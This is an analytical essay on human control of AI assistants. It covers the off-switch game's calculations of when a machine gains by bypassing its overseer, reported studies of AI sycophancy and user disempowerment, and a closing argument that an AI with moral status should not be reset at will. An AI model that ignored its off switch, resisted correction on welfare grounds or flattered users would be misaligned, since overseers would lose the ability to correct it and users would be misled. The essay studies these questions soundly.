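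Wheeler, in *Between Transparency and Intrusion in Smart Machines*, calls a tool "transparent" if its user stops noticing it while using it. He distinguishes this from the other common meaning, that somebody understands exactly how the device works. A program can be transparent in either sense without the other. For example, an engineer may understand every line of a clumsy program that constantly interrupts her. She may also forget that her phone is correcting her spelling, even though she has no idea how it chooses the words.

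Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, wanted people to use computers without noticing them, as they use a hammer. "The most profound technologies are those that disappear," he wrote in 1991. He and his colleague John Seely Brown later called for "calm technology", which stays at the edge of people's attention and moves to the centre when they need it. One of their examples was the *Dangling String* by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko, a plastic cord that hung from a motor wired to an office network. Passing data made the motor twitch, so the cord barely moved when the network was quiet and whirled noisily when it was busy. People could tell that the network was overloaded without reading a display.

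Heidegger and Weiser give good reasons not to make a user watch everything, but the hammer and the string are observable to the people who use them. The carpenter feels a loose hammer head on her next stroke, and the office workers hear the string. They can ignore these things most of the time because they will notice when something needs their attention.

Wheeler worries that a smart machine can disappear without giving its user this protection. He cites a study in which a neural network correctly classified pictures of cars, but no longer classified them as cars after researchers made changes too small for people to see. He then imagines a supermarket trolley that uses such a network to show, by colour, how healthy each product is. Shoppers would soon respond to the colours without thinking. A mistake by the network wouldn't interrupt their shopping, so they would take home the wrong food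 without noticing.

Wheeler suggests aiming for a "sweet spot" between transparency and intrusion, and his model is a road sign. A driver can notice a sign for Edinburgh Castle while driving, and she can question it if it conflicts with what she knows. He finds a similar effect in an experiment by Kalnikaitė, Bird and Rogers, who clipped a small display to shopping trolleys. Its lights showed how far a product had travelled, and a face showed how the shopper's choices compared with a social norm. Shoppers said the display didn't disturb them, but it slowed them down, and they checked more alternatives when the face was neutral or unhappy.

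Wheeler takes the slower shopping as evidence that people could assess the display critically. That is possible, but scanning products takes time anyway, and people who look for alternatives because of an unhappy face may be doing what the display encourages. Neither result shows that they would have noticed a wrong reading. The road sign has the same limitation, since a visitor who has never been to Edinburgh has nothing to compare it with. Similarly, the woman might ask her assistant to move routine meetings silently and mark any change that affects a client. This would be calmer than a full report, but it would protect her only if the assistant knew which meetings involved clients.

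### Responding to reasons instead of commands

The accident surgeons took no instructions from their patient, but they acted for reasons she shared. The theory of meaningful human control applies a similar idea to machines. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces the phrase to a 2013 report on British weapons by the campaign group Article 36. Campaigners wanted people to remain in control of, and responsible for, decisions to use lethal force, but they had no detailed account of what this required.

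Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argued that putting a person "in the loop" isn't enough. She might only press a button by reflex when a light comes on, without the information or the options to do anything else. They proposed two necessary conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
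- *Tracing*: people can always trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

They adapted these from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a process that is her own and responds to reasons. A habit can meet this standard without any decision at the time, and so can a machine that nobody commands at the moment it acts.

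Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, explained tracking with the example of a thermometer. The mercury rises and falls with the temperature and not with the humidity, so it tracks only temperature. Someone who always takes the better-paid job is tracking money, whatever she says about job satisfaction. For tracing, they required at least one relevant person to properly understand the system, both technically and morally.

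By this standard, the assistant would track the woman's reasons if it stopped moving a client's calls once he became important to her, even if she never told it to. This is an attractive alternative to having her approve every change, but it works only if the assistant gets some evidence of her reasons, perhaps from her emails, past choices or complaints.

The two conditions also concern responsibility more than service. An assistant could repeatedly annoy the woman's clients even if it responded well to its designers' reasons and an engineer she has never met understood it perfectly. Meaningful human control would then ensure that she had somebody to blame. This is useful, particularly if that person can also fix the problem, but it wouldn't ensure that the assistant did what she wanted.

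Critics have said that the concept is ill-defined and gives designers too little guidance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues accepted that someone must still decide whose reasons count and how a machine could recognise them. They proposed, among other things, that designers define the situations in which a system should operate as well as those in which it can, and that nobody carry more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system justify. They applied these proposals to a car that can complete whole trips by itself, as its manufacturer advertises, but whose driver must stay alert and take over on request. People are bad at monitoring reliable automation, so the driver may have far more responsibility than real control.

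Liu and Xu set a stricter standard, under which people should understand how an AI system makes decisions and be able to correct it at critical stages. This standard again requires observability and controllability, but only at those stages. Liu and Xu also acknowledge that "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition, so a company's claim to provide it is not very informative until the company explains which definition it is using.

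### Control over goals

Chin and colleagues offer a different reason to doubt that people must control AI systems. They define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, so it depends on whether a person gets what she set out to get, and steering a particular machine is only one way to do that. They give the example of a farmer who can't cook and goes hungry even after a great harvest.

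They also separate levels of control, because a person can lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one. A lorry driver didn't design his brakes and can't redesign them on the road. He can only check them, use them and report a fault, but he may still be in control of his journey. The delivery company may be in control of its schedule without driving the lorry.

Suppose the woman's real goal is to keep her client. If the assistant has no working controls, she can phone him herself, ask a colleague to arrange the visit or stop using the assistant. Chin and colleagues are right that this could be enough. But she must find out that the call has disappeared before he loses patience, and she needs another way to reach him. They say that an entity in control needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, because its surroundings keep changing. In their account, this loop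 is built around the person's goal rather than the machine. She can do without control over the assistant only as long as she has an alternative to it, and a pacemaker patient may have no alternative to the device.

Their definition also excludes goals that a person would achieve without doing anything. People benefit from the sunrise, for example, without controlling it. So even by their definition, a person can get what she wants without being in control, as the accident victim did.

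### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a simple mathematical model that puts a number on the value of human control. In the model, a machine is considering one action. It can act at once and bypass its human overseer, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it proceed or switch the machine off. The machine aims to do what is best for her, but it doesn't know exactly how good or bad the action would be for her.

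Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and that switching off is worth 0. If the machine acts at once, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it defers to a perfect judge, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

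0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

The value of deferring to her falls to 2 when *e* is 0.4, and above that error rate the machine does better by ignoring her. If she can't see what it is about to do and decides by tossing a coin, her error rate is 0.5 and deferring is worth only 1, so giving a switch to someone who knows nothing about the action is worse than having no switch. She could avoid this loss by approving everything, but then the switch would make no difference.

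The judge has to be better when the machine is more likely to be right.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect judge | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.01 |

In each row, deferring is worthwhile as long as the judge is less likely to be wrong than the machine would be if it acted. This rule holds only because good and bad actions have equal and opposite values here. If the bad outcome were much worse than −10, deferring to a less reliable judge could still be worthwhile.

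Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that a machine never does better by bypassing a human who always allows actions that are good for her and stops those that are bad. If the machine is unsure whether its action is good or bad for her, deferring to her is strictly better than acting at once or switching itself off. But a machine that is certain about what she wants has no reason to defer to her if she might make a mistake.

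They then considered a human who makes more mistakes when little is at stake. If the machine's uncertainty follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(*C*).

Here π is the probability that she lets the action proceed, and π′ is the rate at which this probability rises as the action gets better for her. E[π′] is the average of that rate, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. If she presses the switch at random, π′ is zero and the formula can't give a positive incentive. The switch is valuable because she can tell good actions from bad ones, so in this model control depends on observation.

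*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that a machine facing a human of limited rationality will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerating a machine's uncertainty makes it easier to correct but less useful, and that the loss in usefulness grows when the machine has more actions to choose from.

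### What the theorem assumes

The theorem is about whether a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone, and it doesn't prove that a person needs the switch. It also assumes that the machine is already trying to do what is best for her, that it makes only one decision, and that asking her doesn't reduce the value she gets. If each question reduced that value by 1 in the first example, deferring would stop being worthwhile at an error rate of 0.3 instead of 0.4. In the last row of the table, it wouldn't be worthwhile even with a perfect judge.

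Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, identified the further assumptions that the machine maximises expected utility and is certain it will revise its probabilities correctly when it learns something. A machine that follows a decision rule giving extra weight to the worst outcome may do better by its own standards if it avoids information, because it might be misleading. Exact revision is also too hard to compute in general, so real machines can at best approximate it. Neth added that nothing in current designs such as the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, obviously corresponds to these decision rules.

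The machine must also understand the person's answer correctly. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant considers booking a hotel whose value to its user, Alice, is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and deferring to her is worth 40.5. With Neth's figures, if the assistant might hear "yes" as "no" or the reverse, deferring becomes worse than booking without asking once the chance of an error exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The assistant could still ask, but by its own calculation it should then book the hotel even if it hears "no". Only about one "no" in ten would be a misheard "yes", but a hotel she wants is worth 45 to her on average, while one she doesn't want leaves her only 5 worse off on average.

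The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, a machine has obtained a program to delete some files. The person knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of its operating system, and the machine knows which version the program suits. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these values:

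| | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always asks, her best policy is to refuse when she has the old system and agree when she has the new one, which gives an average value of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the machine runs old-version programs without asking and asks only about new-version programs. So under the best policy, the machine sometimes acts without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and it shares her aims.

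But if either the person or the machine could tell the other what they know, they would run the program only when it was suited to the system, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved that when one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone. The machine can always defer to the person without loss if she sees everything it sees, and it never needs to defer if it sees everything she sees. Partial improvements in what either side sees have less predictable effects. In some of the paper's examples, the machine should defer less often when the person has more information.

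The second of these results seriously challenges the argument for necessity. If a machine has all of a person's information and exactly her goals, her control adds nothing. But she usually can't tell whether she has such a machine. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one −10, and no action 0. Her assistant calculates that an action has a 99 per cent chance of being good, when the true chance is 60 per cent, and she judges wrongly 10 per cent of the time. By the assistant's figures, acting is worth 9.8 and deferring to her 8.9, so it acts. At the true chance, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.

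Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the same difficulty with orders in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). When people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what they really want can always do better than one that follows orders literally. But its performance suffers if its model of the person is wrong about what she cares about or how rational she is. Milli and colleagues suggested that robots should sometimes depart from orders but err on the side of obedience. The woman's assistant could then question her instruction to cancel the client's call, but would cancel it if she insisted.

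## Whose control, and in whose interest

Others besides the woman have a claim on her assistant. A provider built it, her employer pays for it, it affects her client's calls, and the public has an interest in how such systems treat people. An assistant can be open and obedient to one of these parties without serving any of the others.

### One assistant, five parties

Suppose her employer, a consulting firm, runs the assistant on its own servers, using a model whose developer has published the weights. The operations manager has a dashboard that shows every employee's calendar, how quickly they answer invitations, and a log of everything the assistant changes. He sets a rule that client calls take priority over anything else on an employee's calendar. He can try the rule on one team, adjust it, or withdraw it and restore the old calendars.

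The woman sees only that her free hours are filling up. She tells the assistant to keep Friday afternoons clear so that she can prepare for the next week. It does so until a client asks for one. The manager's rule, which she doesn't know about, takes priority over her instruction, so the assistant gives the client the time and reports that it has "resolved a conflict".

| Party | What they can see | What they can change | What they may want |
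|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | Every calendar, the rules and the log | The rules and any booking | More hours that the firm can bill |
| The woman | Her own calendar | Her bookings, until a rule overrides her | Time to prepare |
| The model's developer | Nothing, since the model runs on the firm's servers | Later versions, which the firm may ignore | Sales and a good reputation |
| Her client | An invitation | Whether he accepts it | A call that stays where it is |
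| The public | Nothing | The law, slowly | Lawful working hours |

The manager's control over this assistant is no evidence that it serves the woman, though the firm could truthfully say that a human oversees it and can stop it at any time. The firm's rule may be reasonable, since the firm has to look after its clients and pays its employees to help. If the firm rented the assistant as an online service instead, the provider might also be able to read the log, and could change the model overnight without asking even the manager.

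Employees need to know which rules affect them and have some way to contest those rules. Giving everyone the manager's dashboard would be a poor remedy, because employees could then see when their colleagues go to the doctor. Employees may also be more successful contesting rules together than alone. In Germany, for example, an employer with a works council needs its agreement before introducing technology that monitors employees' conduct or performance.

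### When the system steers the user

Each time the woman accepts or declines an invitation, the assistant also gets better at predicting what she will agree to. The manager could use this to regulate her behavior through the feedback loop, by having the assistant propose late calls on the days when she usually gives in.

In *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems*, Rakova and Chowdhury (2019) examined this possibility in recommender systems, which choose the films, songs or products that a person sees. They started from an existing model in which, at each step, the system shows some items and the user clicks on those that interest her. The system updates itself from her clicks, and her interests may shift because of what she has seen. Rakova and Chowdhury found that this model fits Sheridan's account of supervisory control in two ways.

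| Part in supervisory control | If the user supervises | If the recommender supervises |
|---|---|---|
| Display | The recommendations | Her clicks and ratings |
| Controls | Her clicks and ratings | The recommendations |
| What the supervisor regulates | The recommender | Her interests |

This symmetry is unsurprising, because each side responds to the other. Which side steers more depends on how fast each of them adapts. Suppose violent films make up 20 per cent of what a user wants and 60 per cent of what the system recommends. Every week her taste moves a fraction *a* of the way towards the recommendations, and they move a fraction *b* of the way towards her taste. The two shares eventually meet at

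(20*b* + 60*a*) / (*a* + *b*).

If *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.4, they meet at 28 per cent, so the system has mostly followed her. If we swap the two speeds, they meet at 52 per cent, and she has mostly followed the system. The recommendations end up matching her taste exactly in both cases, so a company that measures only how well it predicts her clicks would count them as equally successful.

To detect such differences, Rakova and Chowdhury defined a measure called "barrier-to-exit", which is meant to represent the effort a user must make before the system registers a change in her preferences. For each category of film, they multiply each of her ratings by the film's relevance to the category and add up the results to get a score. They set thresholds two standard deviations above and below the recent average. The barrier is the sum of her scores between crossing the upper threshold and crossing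 the lower one. If her scores for horror films on the way down are 12, 9 and 6, the barrier is 27.

Rakova and Chowdhury calculated their measure for a user of the film site MovieLens. The site had not published its lists of recommendations, so the measure uses only her ratings. A system that stopped recommending horror at once and one that never stopped would get the same score if she rated the same films in the same way. Someone who rated twice as many such films at every step would also face a barrier twice as high, however quickly the system responded. Rakova and Chowdhury presented the measure as a rough proxy and admitted that it does not generalise easily from one user to many. Their suggestion for using it is better than the measure itself. The user could watch the score and adjust the thresholds, so that she and the system monitor each other.

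Control theory also provides the parts for DECAI ("Design-Enhanced Control of AI systems"), a model that Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, proposed for studying repeated use of AI. In DECAI the AI is the controller, like a thermostat, and the user is the process it regulates, like the temperature of a room. The interface does two jobs. It is the actuator, which presents the AI's output to the user, and the sensor, which collects her response. The next output is

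*O*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*O*(*t*), α · *I*(*t*)),

where *O* is the AI's output, *I* is what the interface has recorded of the user's response, and α is the weight that the system gives to it.

The difference between what a user does or wants and what the interface records gives a designer a lot of power. On TikTok, according to the 2024 paper, the "not interested" button was hidden, and a user had to open the share menu or hold a finger on the screen to find it. The hypothesis is that a teenager who sees a harmful video, and recognises it as harmful, will probably not find the button. The system records her watch time accurately but wrongly counts it as interest, and shows her more.

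DECAI is a way to generate hypotheses like this one, but its inventors did not test them. Research on long-term effects was also thin when they wrote, with only about a quarter of the 27 articles they reviewed mentioning such effects, and those only briefly. Their most debatable choice is the controller's goal, which is to minimise harm to the user. They chose it to help people investigate harm, but a company could run the same loop to maximise viewing time. An investigator would therefore have to find out the real controller's goal before using the model to explain its behaviour.

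### Handing over judgement

An assistant can displace a user's judgement even if nobody designed it to steer them. *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) studied software that estimates when a user needs help and offers it unasked. Participants' accounts suggested that some might start to delay acting in the hope that help would arrive.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this problem, comes from Anthropic and two outside research groups. It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The study defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it makes a user's beliefs less accurate, or makes her value judgements or actions less true to her own values. Because a transcript seldom reveals what someone really values, the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment.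 They also counted signs that it had happened, such as regret or an action based on a false belief.

| What the study looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that beliefs were actually distorted | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs of actions against the user's own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in talk about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
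| The same, in software development | Below 1% |

In one group of conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic interest. Claude wrote complete messages for them, with emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before replying. These users could read every word and decide whether to send it. Some people who sent messages drafted by Claude later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues more generally that having the final say over what an AI has written does not by itself give a person control over the action it carries out.

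Users rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more favorably than the average conversation. A company that trains its assistant on such ratings may teach it to please people in ways they would not later endorse. Sharma and colleagues also acknowledged that the ratings might reflect a real wish to defer to someone else, which isn't always a mistake.

The figures are uncertain in both directions. A user who regrets a message may never return to tell Claude about it, so the counts of actual harm are probably too low. Claude models also did the grading, and more than 95 per cent of their grades fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. But "moderate" and "severe" are only one level apart, so the rate of severe cases could be quite wrong. The potential for harm appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had given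 feedback, but the kind of people who give feedback may have changed. The study also had no comparison group, and some of these users might otherwise have taken equally bad advice from a friend.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies, with 3,075 participants, of sycophantic AI, which readily affirms whatever a user believes. Over three weeks of talking to such an AI, people became nearly as likely to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They also reported less satisfaction with their real social interactions. When offered a choice of styles, most preferred the sycophantic one because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. Seeking advice from software isn't in itself a loss of control, but these people were choosing an adviser for how it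 made them feel, which has little to do with whether it was right.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) blames some of this on chatbot design, citing research arguing that a single confident answer in an agreeable tone removes the friction that independent judgement needs. Some friction is easy to add, for example by having the assistant ask a user what she wants to say before it drafts anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls it an open empirical question whether people permanently lose abilities they stop practising. Even a lasting loss may not matter much. Sharma and colleagues pointed out that someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars, but has GPS, is no less able to live by her values.

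### Critics of human-centred AI

Shneiderman's framework belongs to the "human-centred AI" movement, which promises to design AI around people. Critics of the movement argue that the word "human" is too vague to protect anyone.

Ryan (2025), in *We're only human after all*, draws on the philosopher Michel Foucault's view that the idea of "the human" is a recent invention that might not last. Ryan argues that people are already at the centre of AI, since they build it, profit from it and supply its data. He also argues that hardly anyone defends the "machine-centred" approach that advocates of human-centred AI oppose. He doubts that more human control will reduce harmful bias, because the bias comes from human data, design choices and interpretation.

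The best reply is that these are different humans. An applicant rejected by a hiring system may notice a pattern that the engineer who chose its data missed, and has more reason to complain about it. Ryan's argument therefore works against "human control" as a slogan, but not against giving particular people the means to correct particular mistakes. Rejecting a narrow idea of the human also doesn't require giving up on human-centred AI. Braun and Meacham (2024), in *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI*, criticise the movement too, but propose a broader view of people that includes their vulnerability and capacity for novelty.

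Guest (2025) argues in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* that AI is necessarily human-centred. She defines AI as any relationship in which an artefact appears to do some of a person's cognitive work, so even an abacus or an alarm clock can count. She distinguishes these relationships by whether the artefact replaces that work harmlessly, enhances the person's abilities or displaces them. An abacus enhances mental arithmetic because its user learns a new skill. Guest classifies image generators, companion chatbots and language models that write essays as displacement in every case. She adds that these systems rely on badly paid workers whose labour users never see. These workers are also humans in the loop, but they have no say in what the systems are for.

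Her own calculator example is the strongest argument against such a sweeping verdict. She thinks a calculator harms a child who hasn't learned to add, but not an adult who has. By the same reasoning, experienced writers who have an assistant draft a letter to the water company lose nothing they care about, while a student who has it write all his essays may never learn to construct an argument. The point about hidden workers still holds, because it doesn't depend on what happens to the user's skills.

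Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop". Sheridan's remote-controlled machines have a real loop, because they report back to the operator who instructs them. A system that helps to decide who gets a loan collects information from many places and issues a decision, which doesn't normally return to them. Calling the official who signs it "in the loop" makes the system sound safe without explaining what she does, much as "greenwashing" makes a product sound clean. The phrase can also have legal value. Some protections in the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company benefits from saying that a person took part. (The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.)

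Wilson and colleagues concede that real loops exist where people operate machines remotely or correct a model as it learns. A defender of the phrase "human in the loop" could add that a lender can create the missing feedback by letting applicants appeal and by lending to a few of the people it would normally reject to see whether they repay. The idea of a loop is useful here because it shows what is missing. It is fair to ask anyone who claims to have a human in the loop what information that person gets back and what she can change.

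### Answers for a whole community

Some effects of a technology are beyond any single user's control, however good her settings are. If every client's assistant is designed to negotiate with another assistant, a user who works with those clients will need one whether she wants it or not.

Ivan Illich, an Austrian priest and social critic, called this problem a "radical monopoly" in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973). Cars had one in Los Angeles because the city had grown around them until people could hardly get anywhere on foot. Illich contrasted such technology with "convivial" tools, which anyone can easily use, as often or as seldom as they like, for purposes they choose, without preventing others from doing the same. The telephone was one of his examples, because anyone who could afford a call could say what they liked to whomever they liked, and no official could decide the content in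 advance.

Illich wanted communities to balance convivial tools with other kinds, and to set political limits on tools that were making people dependent. His standard is helpful for judging an assistant because it includes people's freedom not to use a tool. It is less helpful where expertise matters. Few patients would give up a pacemaker for a more convivial device, even though a pacemaker fails nearly every part of his definition.

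In *Society-in-the-Loop* (2018), the computer scientist Iyad Rahwan thought that a human in the loop suited a narrow task with an agreed goal. In his view, when a system affects many people with conflicting interests, society also has to decide which values take priority, who benefits and who bears the burdens, and then check that the system complies. Rahwan called this procedure an algorithmic social contract.

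Self-driving cars show why Rahwan thought users' choices were not enough. In 2016 he, Jean-François Bonnefon and Azim Shariff found that people approved of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians, but would rather ride in cars that put their passengers' safety first. If every owner controlled this setting, pedestrians would have no say in choices that affected their safety.

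Society is an awkward controller of AI systems because its members have different aims, and a majority may agree to a rule that burdens a minority. It also responds slowly. By the time an inquiry reports on a system, the provider may have replaced it several times, and a strong correction based on old information can make matters worse. Faster checks, such as a regulator's right to inspect the current version, would reduce the delay but would not resolve the disagreement over aims.

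### Limits on a user's control

Other people's interests can also be a reason to give a user less control. Suppose two flatmates share a thermostat, and one wants 18 degrees while the other wants 22. Only one of them can have full control. The woman's calendar is similar, because every meeting in it also belongs to someone else. Her assistant would serve her better in one respect if it could read her colleagues' private appointments, but they have good reason to forbid it.

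A user may also want to hurt someone. Sharma and colleagues excluded conversations that showed malicious intent from their study, on the grounds that an assistant should not empower such users. This seems right, but it means that we want more from an assistant than service to its user, and that someone other than the user must set the limits of that service. At present the provider largely sets them, and the user usually can't inspect or appeal its judgement.

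The philosopher Sven Nyholm asked whether the machine's interests might also count. In *A new control problem?* (2022), he observed that writers on AI tend to treat control as good and its loss as bad. With people, we consider self-control a virtue but think it wrong to want complete control over someone else. If an AI system had moral status, meaning that its interests mattered for its own sake, complete control over it could be wrong for the same reason. Nyholm thought there was a problem even without moral status, because the more a robot resembles a human being, the more its owner's total control over it represents the domination of one person by another.

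He saw less difficulty when a person controls a technology as part of herself, since this might be a kind of self-control. Mann meant his wearable computer to feel like part of its wearer, so it is a good candidate, unlike a humanoid servant.

Vacek replied in *Two remarks on the new AI control problem* (2023) that hardly anyone needs complete control, and that we should instead ask about considerable control. He also denied that controlling another person is wrong by default. When one person is responsible for what another does, considerable control may be unproblematic or even desirable. A parent, for instance, should be able to stop a small child from running into the road.

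This weakens Nyholm's comparison. It also suits present systems well, because nobody has shown that a calendar assistant has interests, and somebody must answer for what it does. But the control we accept over other people comes with protections for them. Parents must use their control for the child's good and give it up as she grows, and an employee can resign. If a machine had moral status, neither example would justify letting its owner reset it whenever it disagreed with him.
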